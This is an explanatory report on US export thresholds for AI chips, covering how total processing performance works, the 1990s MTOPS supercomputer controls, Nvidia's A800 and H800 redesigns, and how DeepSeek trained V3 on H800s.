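# Whether performance limits on individual chips can track AI capability

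## What a chip threshold measures and what AI capability depends on

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers the export rules, decides which chips to restrict mainly by how fast a single chip can compute. A chip threshold is the performance level at or above which an exporter needs a license. BIS has revised its thresholds several times, and chip designers have responded with products that fall just below them. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether limiting the performance of single chips can hold back what a country does with AI.

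The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies restricting advanced chips on the grounds that they train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. A chip threshold directly restricts only the chips, although the controls are ultimately aimed at these uses.

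### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. *AI Chips*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines such a chip as one that is faster and more efficient at AI calculations in exchange for being worse at other kinds. Other AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own AI chips.

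Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a large body of text or other data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. *Estimation*, a methods document from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives a rule of thumb for how many arithmetic operations each takes. For each token (a word or piece of a word), inference takes about two operations per parameter. Training takes about six, two for the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token at inference and 420 billion in training.

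A training run uses thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Inference consists of many separate requests, each of which needs only a few chips.

### How a threshold works in the license system

A chip threshold triggers a license requirement rather than a ban. The exporter must apply to BIS before shipping the chip to certain destinations or buyers, and BIS reviews the application under the policy it has announced for that kind of application. A presumption of denial makes refusal the default, and the applicant has to persuade officials otherwise. A presumption of approval makes approval the default, while case-by-case review has no default.

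Under the October 2023 rules, the license decision depends on the buyer as well as the chip. In CSET's analysis of the H100, BIS would probably deny a license to ship the chip to China, or to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, because Alibaba has its headquarters in China. It would probably approve the same shipment to a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. An application for a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent would get case-by-case review.

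License review policy affects how many companies apply. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, subject to conditions. BIS estimated in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

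### What the rules measure

The central measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and the January 2026 rule still relies on it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the inputs. An exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations per second on the manufacturer's datasheet by the bit length. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the level in one of the agency's tests, with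 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the standard server version of the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense operations, which skip nothing, and this halves the figure to about 989 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit calculation gives the same result, because the chip performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which is then multiplied by 8. At 64 bits, the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 4,300. BIS uses the highest result, so the H100's TPP is about 15,800.

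Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, so a raw count of operations would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. TPP multiplies by bit length to remove this effect, but doing so also hides the advantage of chips that speed up at low precision. Developers now do much of their work with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and for that work such a chip is more useful than one with the same TPP that does not speed up.

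BIS requires exporters to add up the TPP of all the processing units in an integrated circuit, and CSET notes that this legal term is broad enough to include several chips on one circuit board. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the threshold by splitting a fast processor into slower chips and mounting them on one board. But the calculation does not add TPP across separate boards, even when a data center uses a thousand of them.

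Three other quantities recur in the rules and in the arguments about them:

- Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area, meaning the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon made with modern (non-planar) transistors. It serves as a rough indicator of how advanced the design and manufacturing are. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, gives the H100 a density of 19.4, which implies a die of about 814 square millimetres.
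- Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its attached memory. For the H100 it is 3,350 gigabytes per second.
- Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The legal definition adds together both directions and all of the chip's connections, but leaves out links to other chips in the same package. The H100 has 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and 128 over the standard PCIe connection.

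Memory bandwidth matters most for inference. If the 70-billion-parameter model takes up one byte per parameter, the chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory to generate one token for one user. An H100 can do this about 48 times a second. Generating 48 tokens per second takes about 7 trillion operations per second, less than half of one percent of the chip's 8-bit peak. Operators can use much more of that computing capacity by serving many users at once, so that each pass through memory produces many tokens, but memory bandwidth still limits the speed of much inference work. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that training needs both high TPP and high memory bandwidth, while for inference bandwidth is often the more important of the two.

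Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027 uses TPP for the same conversion. The two methods usually agree, but they differ for a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16. If such a chip matches the H100 at 16 bits, it counts as one H100-equivalent by TPP and as half of one by 8-bit speed.

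### From chip speed to training compute

The total number of operations that go into training a model is its training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues wrote out in 2022 how to estimate it from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × running time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50% for large training runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, so at 30% utilization the total comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

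TPP measures only the second factor in this product. Suppose a developer with 1,000 H100s trains a model for 30 days at 40% utilization. If the developer could buy only a chip a quarter as fast, that chip's TPP would be just under 4,000. This is below the 4,800 in BIS's example, though a density test might still cover the chip.

| Setup | Chips | Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Utilization | Days | Training compute (operations) |
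|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 989 | 40% | 30 | 1.03 × 10²⁴ |
| Quarter-speed chip, more chips | 4,000 | 247 | 40% | 30 | 1.03 × 10²⁴ |
| Quarter-speed chip, more time | 1,000 | 247 | 40% | 120 | 1.03 × 10²⁴ |
| Quarter-speed chip, lower utilization | 5,333 | 247 | 30% | 30 | 1.03 × 10²⁴ |

All four rows describe enough compute to train a 50-billion-parameter model on about 3.4 trillion tokens, but each substitution has drawbacks. Four times as many chips need more space, networking and probably more power. If the larger system runs less efficiently, as in the last row, the developer needs even more chips. A slower run is also smaller relative to competing runs by the time it finishes. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, the largest competing runs grow by about 40% in the 90 extra days that the slower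 run takes.

Epoch AI broke down the trend for those leading models and found that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* gives the same result as shares of the growth: about 40% from more chips, 33% from longer training and 27% from better chips. These figures describe developers who could buy the fastest chips available, so they do not show how far a developer without those chips could increase the number of chips or the training time. They do show that using more chips for longer is ordinary practice in the industry, and was so before there were export rules to work around.

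### From training compute to capability

More compute generally produces a better model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* treats this as an established finding, and its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* attributes a significant portion of recent improvement to growth in compute. The relationship is strongest within one family of models, where the developer changes little besides scale and Epoch AI can predict benchmark scores from compute. Predictions are less accurate across models with different designs, data or training methods, though compute and scores still correlate. When Epoch AI's researchers estimated the compute behind the leading models of 2024 from their test scores, they compared them only with models of similar algorithmic efficiency, because a better training method can substitute for additional chips.

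Capability also depends on the compute used at inference. A model that works through a problem at length, or a group of models acting as agents, uses far more operations per task than a model that answers immediately. A country short of chips may therefore be able to train a strong model but unable to run it for many users, or for long on hard problems.

Peak speed is a poor guide to how much inference a stock of chips can deliver. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running one mid-2020s model. The 40-fold range comes from varying the length of the text in each request while holding the chips constant.

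### Two meanings of "track"

The question of whether chip thresholds can track AI capability has two readings, and people who argue about it often move between them.

On one reading, a measure tracks capability if chips with higher scores are more useful for AI. TPP does this roughly. It easily separates an H100 from a laptop processor, but it is less reliable among serious AI chips. McGuire, citing researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, notes that Huawei's Ascend 910C has 80% of the H100's TPP but delivers 60% of its performance. For inference, the ranking can change with the task. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) shows that AI agents differ widely in how much memory bandwidth and capacity they need per unit of computation, so the best chip for one agent may be mediocre for another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents, measured by an index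 that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

On the other reading, a threshold tracks capability if it limits what a country or company can build. This is difficult because training compute also depends on the number of chips and how long they run, which a cap on speed per chip does not restrict. A threshold that ranked chips perfectly would limit nothing if buyers could order as many chips below it as they liked, and one that ranked them crudely might still limit a great deal if buyers had no good substitute for the chips above it.

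An exporter can calculate TPP from a chip's datasheet before the sale, without knowing what the buyer will do, and any rival measure has to match this practical advantage. Utilization, running time and the size of the buyer's data center become known only later, if ever. The advantage is smaller for foundries, which make chips from other companies' designs. CSET points out that foundries lack the technology to check an incoming design file against the performance limits and mostly rely on what the customer tells them.

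### Three objections and the defenders' reply

Critics make three claims against chip thresholds, and each can be tested.

If a fixed performance limit leaves out something that matters for AI, chip designers can cut what the rule counts and keep the rest. Nvidia designed chips to fit below the October 2022 limits, and CSET recounts that BIS concluded such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability." The argument that designers can work around a limit is strong only if the redesigned chips perform close to the restricted ones in real use.

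*Aggregation.* Buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as in the table above. CSET suggests that US officials had the same worry when they extended the 2023 rules to less powerful chips. The strength of this objection depends on how much it costs to make many weak chips work as one system, and on whether enough of them are for sale.

Chips improve, so any fixed performance threshold goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, or roughly tenfold in five years. The Biden administration expected to update its rules annually, and in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology." If the threshold stays fixed while the best chips get faster, buyers held below it fall further behind the leaders, but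 better algorithms let them do more with the chips they have.

Defenders reply to all three that a threshold does not have to make anything impossible, because raising an opponent's costs can be enough. BIS itself wrote of "preventing or limiting" dangerous uses. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar of chip doubles about every 2.5 years and computation per watt about every 2.7. At those rates, a buyer confined to chips five years behind the leaders would pay around four times as much for hardware, and well over three times as much for electricity, to do the same work. That estimate fits old chips better than chips redesigned to comply, which can use current manufacturing and may raise costs much less.

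The reply is stronger where chips are scarce as well as expensive. McGuire calculates that Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, even if it made twice as many chips as the highest public estimate. On those numbers, China could not make enough chips domestically to compensate for their lower quality. But McGuire attributes this shortage largely to separate controls on chipmaking equipment, and the shortage would not stop a buyer from importing large numbers of foreign chips that fall below the threshold.

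## Earlier performance limits on exported computers (1990s to 2006)

Critics made much the same objections to earlier US export controls. From 1991 to 2006, the United States used a single measure of speed to decide which computers needed an export license. Those rules applied mainly to whole machines, from ordinary computers to supercomputers.

### How the measure worked

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control exports jointly. Officials at first worked from a list of about ten named machines, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance level, so that any new machine above it automatically came under the controls.

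The limits used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a measure that CoCom, the Western allies' export control committee, had adopted in 1990. CTP was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter took each processor's maximum theoretical calculation rate, adjusted it for word length (the number of bits in each number), and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. The adjustment multiplied the rate by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), so a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. TPP weights operations in proportion to bit length, so a 16-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one.

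CTP depended only on hardware. It partly accounted for bandwidth inside the machine, but not for software or the buyer's purpose. Its designers wanted one simple number that would work for every kind of computer.

The controls were meant to prevent the use of exported computers for certain military work. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush named codebreaking, strategic defense and anti-submarine warfare. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists the computer speeds that support particular military tasks. Simulating nuclear blasts took about 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, and three-dimensional modeling for nuclear weapons took 46,000 to 76,000. Such figures are only rough guides to what a task requires. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced US fighter of its time, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Simulating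 a nuclear explosion also requires data from real tests, which few countries have.

### Successive thresholds

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close allies in Tier 1 needed no licenses, while Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most of the debate was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the general supercomputer threshold for 1991 and 1994, and the license threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 from 1996 on.

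| Date of decision | Threshold (MTOPS) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The United States had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One level for civilian and military buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | In effect from March 2001 |
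| January 2002 | 190,000 | In effect from March 2002; the last increase in MTOPS |

Between 1996 and 2002 the threshold rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months.

Congress slowed the process after learning that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons centers had obtained American computers. A law passed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. To raise the notification level, the president had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the new level would allow, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level took effect six months after the report.

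The president could still raise the license threshold immediately, and did so in August 2000, to 28,000 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. Until then, exporters could send a 20,000-MTOPS computer to China without a license unless a department objected. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Congress cut the notice period to 60 days in October 2000. The increases of 2001 and 2002 each took effect about two months after they were announced.

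### The controllability test

Goodman and colleagues identified three conditions for a threshold to make sense. Some important military problems must require powerful computers, some countries of concern must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. They used these conditions to derive lower and upper bounds for the threshold.

The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that a country of concern can get despite the controls, either by building it or by buying it on a market that nobody can police. A computer is hard to control if it is small, easy to expand and sold through many channels, and if many companies produce it in large numbers. A threshold below this bound burdens exporters without keeping much from anyone. The upper bound is the speed required by the least demanding important application that needs a computer faster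 than the lower bound. A threshold above the upper bound would let countries of concern buy computers fast enough for that application.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of weapons research applications began at about 7,000 and a group of military operations at about 10,000, so a threshold could be set between roughly 5,000 and 7,000. The administration chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3. But Goodman and colleagues forecast that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Better algorithms were also reducing the speed that any given application needed. A range for the threshold would remain only if new, more demanding applications appeared, and the study advised the government to recalculate both bounds at least once a year.

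Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past." They found plenty of military applications but had trouble finding any that met three conditions: it was vital to security, a country of concern would probably pursue it, and lacking computers at a controllable level of performance would severely hold it back.

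The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, disputed the evidence for the lower bound. GAO's Harold Johnson testified at a September 1998 hearing, printed as the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), that the 1995 study lacked data to show that the machines were uncontrollable. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to obey US rules. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

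Four months earlier, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, had declared that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available. The two agencies were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether a foreign company would supply the machine. The bureau pointed to a worldwide trade in new and used computers through mail order and resellers, which buyers could use without needing a foreign manufacturer.

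The higher thresholds reduced license applications from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 high-performance computers without individual licenses. Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, a distinction Johnson called very difficult.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues gave little weight to clusters, which are separate computers networked into one system. But they warned that the controls could fail if the industry moved from powerful individual machines to "uncontrollable building blocks" that buyers could combine, and this happened within five years.

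GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the threshold at the time. That equals the combined ratings of about 20 of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000. GAO warned against adding ratings this way, because a cluster loses time distributing work and exchanging results, but the sum still gives a rough idea of how few ordinary processors a buyer needed to pass the limit.

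Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that connecting computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30% to their cost. The clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Much of the software was free, and universities around the world taught the programming methods. Running a cluster was harder than building one, since staff had to do by hand much of what a vendor's software did on a commercial supercomputer. Livermore thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labor was cheap.

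Some problems cannot be split into parts that separate computers can solve at the same time, and some battlefield tasks need answers too quickly for a cluster. Specialized supercomputers with very fast access to memory therefore kept some military value. Industry experts estimated the market for them at about 300 a year, few enough to control. The case for a threshold was much stronger for these machines than for computing power in general.

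GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. It also criticized the president's reports justifying the 2000 increases. The August report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and it left out what clusters could do. The administration had picked 28,000 because manufacturers expected to sell a 26,000-MTOPS machine widely in early 2001. It raised the limit as the lower bound in the Stanford test rose, and paid little attention to the upper bound.

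This method could fail even as a guide to the market. The threshold of 190,000 MTOPS, set in 2002, matched the performance of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. According to IT World Canada, GAO later found that such servers had not become widely available and that only one of ten companies surveyed had one.

### The alternatives

GAO collected 12 ideas for replacing or supplementing the system, together with the views of government and industry experts, but did not test whether any would work. The main ones were:

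| Idea | Attraction | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Simple, and needs no revision when processors get faster | No more accurate than MTOPS; experts disagree on what a processor is |
| Use Linpack, a standard speed test | The industry already accepts it | The result depends on the operating system, and designers could work around any fixed test |
| Tie the threshold to sales | It rises with the market | Sales data may be unreliable and do not reflect security needs |
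| Rate a computer by the most processors it can hold | Covers later upgrades | Buyers can still link separate computers |
| Restrict networking equipment | Targets clusters directly | The equipment is cheap and on sale worldwide |
| Control bandwidth between processor and memory | Singles out supercomputers that clusters cannot replace | The Defense Department was still working out a method |
| Monitor computers remotely after the sale | Tracks the machine | Needs the buyer's cooperation and does not reveal the use |

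In 1991, the year MTOPS came into use, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested tying them to the market with an index. An index would have kept the thresholds up to date, but it would not have solved the problem of clusters.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, went further in a 2001 study by James Lewis, *Computer Exports and National Security in a Global Era*. As McLoughlin and Fergusson summarize it, CSIS saw no technical substitute for MTOPS because high-performance computing was no longer done mainly on single machines. It recommended abolishing the measure, and with it the export controls on these computers. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, also wanted to drop MTOPS but preferred to control software instead. GAO's experts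 doubted that software controls would add much, since secrecy rules already protected the most sensitive programs and nobody could control commercial ones.

Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none. They said it gave everyone a common classification and that officials could raise the limit as technology advanced. President Clinton, however, said in January 2001 that he favored ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard. He kept them because the law required it.

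The government lifted most limits sooner on ordinary processors sold separately. In January 2003 it stopped requiring licenses to export general-purpose microprocessors above 6,500 MTOPS to most destinations, but it still required them for military buyers and military uses in countries such as China and Russia.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that succeeded CoCom, approved a new measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). BIS adopted it in April 2006 and set the Tier 3 threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of weighted operations per second).

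APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific simulations use. It multiplies a processor's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. APP was simpler than CTP, and its weights separated specialized supercomputers from machines built with ordinary processors.

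APP was still a theoretical peak and left out the speed of memory. Its rules also barred exporters from adding together the performance of computers joined by a local network, so it still did not cover clusters. Critics had already objected that a switch to teraflops would merely replace one measure of speed with another. The emphasis on 64-bit work also makes APP a poor measure for AI. For the H100, it would include the 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second but not the 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second that make the chip valuable for training.

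### How far the precedent applies to AI chips

Like TPP, CTP rated a single product by its theoretical peak performance, regardless of how many the buyer combined. In 1991 a single supercomputer could do the work that worried officials, and clusters only later became a way around the limit. The omission matters more for AI because training a leading model requires combining thousands of chips.

The supply of parts is very different now. The clusters of 2000 used processors from ordinary personal computers, which manufacturers shipped in numbers too large for any government to track. American dominance of the market for finished supercomputers did not help, because buyers could assemble their own from these parts. AI chips come from few suppliers, and if McGuire's estimate of Huawei's output is right, a Chinese buyer could get few of them elsewhere. If AI chips below the threshold prove too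 useful, the United States can lower the threshold to cover them, which was not realistic for office computers.

The scale of AI training also makes export controls easier to enforce. A laboratory in 2000 could pass the threshold with a few dozen ordinary processors, whereas a developer training a leading AI model on weaker chips needs many thousands, along with the power and fast networking to run them. Orders that large are harder to hide and easier to refuse, but a threshold on single chips doesn't block them if each chip falls below it.

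The upper bound is harder to define for AI. A given nuclear simulation needs a fixed amount of computing, so a country that has reached that level can keep running it. Leading AI models have no fixed requirement, because developers keep increasing the amount of computing they use. A threshold can therefore preserve a lead in AI even after it no longer prevents any particular application.

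## The first AI chip threshold and the A800 and H800 (October 2022 to October 2023)

On October 7, 2022, BIS set its first performance limit on individual AI chips. The limit combined a chip's computing speed and its interconnect bandwidth, and it applied mainly to exports to China. The older limits on whole computers, measured in Adjusted Peak Performance, stayed in force. Within about a month, Chinese server makers were advertising a chip that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the new limit.

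### The two conditions

Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued, a chip needed a license only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score was an early version of TPP.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and all connections but leaving out links to memory chips.

Exporters used the highest value for each figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The bandwidth condition also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the listed rate, so a manufacturer could not comply by slowing the connection with a setting the buyer could reverse. BIS reviewed applications to ship these chips to China under a presumption of denial.

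Gupta and Reddie (2023) pointed out in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* that the two numbers almost exactly match those of Nvidia's A100, the company's leading AI chip before the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connection carries 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 far exceeded both limits.

Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, explained the rule's purpose in a public briefing. BIS expected advanced AI to improve military decision-making, planning and logistics, as well as electronic warfare and signals interception. Kendler said the United States had previously tried to keep a relative lead over its competitors and now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). But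 BIS also wanted to disrupt trade as little as possible, so it limited the rule to the most advanced chips then in existence. When asked how BIS defined AI, Kendler replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

In the briefing, Kendler described the interconnect condition but gave no separate reason for it. One likely reason is that a fast connection suggests a chip is meant for large training runs. The same rule also restricted chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. Another likely reason is that the condition spared fast chips made for other purposes, above all gaming. When BIS dropped the condition a year later, it also introduced an exemption for consumer chips.

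### The redesign

Nvidia confirmed on November 7, 2022 that it was offering a chip called the A800 in China. A Chinese distributor listed its chip-to-chip transfer rate as 400 gigabytes per second, down from the A100's 600 (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it." It also said that production had begun in the third quarter, which is close to when the rule was published, or even before. Nvidia had time to prepare because the Commerce Department had told it in late August that the A100 would need a license.

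The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Nvidia cut the NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and reduced the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic. The second change hardly affects AI training, which mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits the H800 was as fast as the H100. DeepSeek measured 432 trillion useful operations per second on each H800 and gave this as 43.7% of the peak, which implies a peak of about 988 trillion.

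| Chip | Processing score | NVLink bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | License needed for China under the October 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The rule counted all connections, so the H800's total also included its PCIe link. If that link ran at the H100's rate of 128 gigabytes per second, the total was 528, still below the threshold of 600.

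The rule restricted a chip only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. A designer could avoid the rule by lowering either one, and would naturally choose the one customers would miss least. If a chip's interconnect was below 600 gigabytes per second, the rule put no limit on its computing speed. The H800's score was more than three times the threshold, and Nvidia could have sold even faster chips with the same 400-gigabyte-per-second interconnect.

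If either condition alone had triggered the license requirement, Nvidia would have had to lower both figures. To get under 4,800, the H100 would have lost about 70% of its computing speed. But such a test would also have covered chips with little connection to AI, such as those that move data through network equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said it had not meant to restrict telecommunications equipment.

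Nvidia's accounts do not list sales of the A800 and H800 separately. The company had warned that the restrictions could affect about $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter. Gupta and Reddie put the price of an A100 at more than $6,000 or more than $15,000, depending on its memory. At those prices, $400 million would buy at most about 67,000 of the cheaper version or 27,000 of the more expensive one. These figures roughly indicate how much business Nvidia wanted to keep, not how many redesigned chips it sold.

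### What slower interconnect costs in training

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide the work among many. Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, while separate servers communicate over a slower network. The redesign slowed NVLink but not the network between servers.

Each server in DeepSeek's cluster held eight H800s, each with its own network card that carried 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction on the H800, four times as much as the card, and 450 on the H100, nine times as much. Nvidia had therefore slowed the faster of the two connections and left the slower one unchanged.

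How much a slower NVLink hurts a developer depends on how the work is divided among the chips. It does the most harm to tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the calculations of a single layer of the model and must repeatedly combine their partial results, which requires a very fast connection. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles different layers and passes on only its finished results. In data parallelism, groups of chips process different parts of the training text and combine their adjustments to the model at the end of each step.

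Suppose H100s spend 80% of each training step calculating and 20% waiting for data to arrive over NVLink. On H800s, calculation takes the same time but the transfers take 2.25 times as long, so the waiting grows from 20% to 45% of the original step time. The developer would need 25% more time or at least 25% more chips. If the chips can calculate while the data are traveling, however, the developer may need almost no extra time or chips.

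When the A800 appeared, an industry analyst told Lee that it was a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. This was reasonable to expect for software written for the A100, but it was unclear how much of the lost performance developers could recover by redesigning their models and software.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek (2024) published the most detailed public account of such a redesign. In December 2024, the company released DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters that it had trained on 2,048 H800s. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

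The main part of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to prepare the model for longer texts and 5,000 for final tuning, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. The figure excludes earlier research and test runs.

V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token in training, so the main run took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and a utilization of 39% gives the same result.

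The model's design kept this number low. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts. In each of these layers, a token passes through only eight of 256 experts, plus one that processes every token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. By comparison, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model uses all its parameters for every token and needs about 2,450 billion operations per token in training.

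A mixture-of-experts model saves computation but adds communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips had to send tokens to their experts and back in each of these layers. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. Developers often use tensor parallelism to fit a large model into the chips' memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. For example, the chips discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed.

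Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and the token would have to be sent over the slow network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The sending chip transmitted the token once to each of those servers, and NVLink then carried it to the right chips inside. This halved the worst-case network traffic for each token.

NVLink had capacity to spare even at its reduced speed. For this part of the work, the bottleneck was the network between servers, which the export rule had not slowed. NVLink delivered about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, 3.2 times the speed of that network. DeepSeek calculated that a token could therefore use an average of 3.2 experts in each server without extra delay, or about 13 across four servers, but V3 used only eight.

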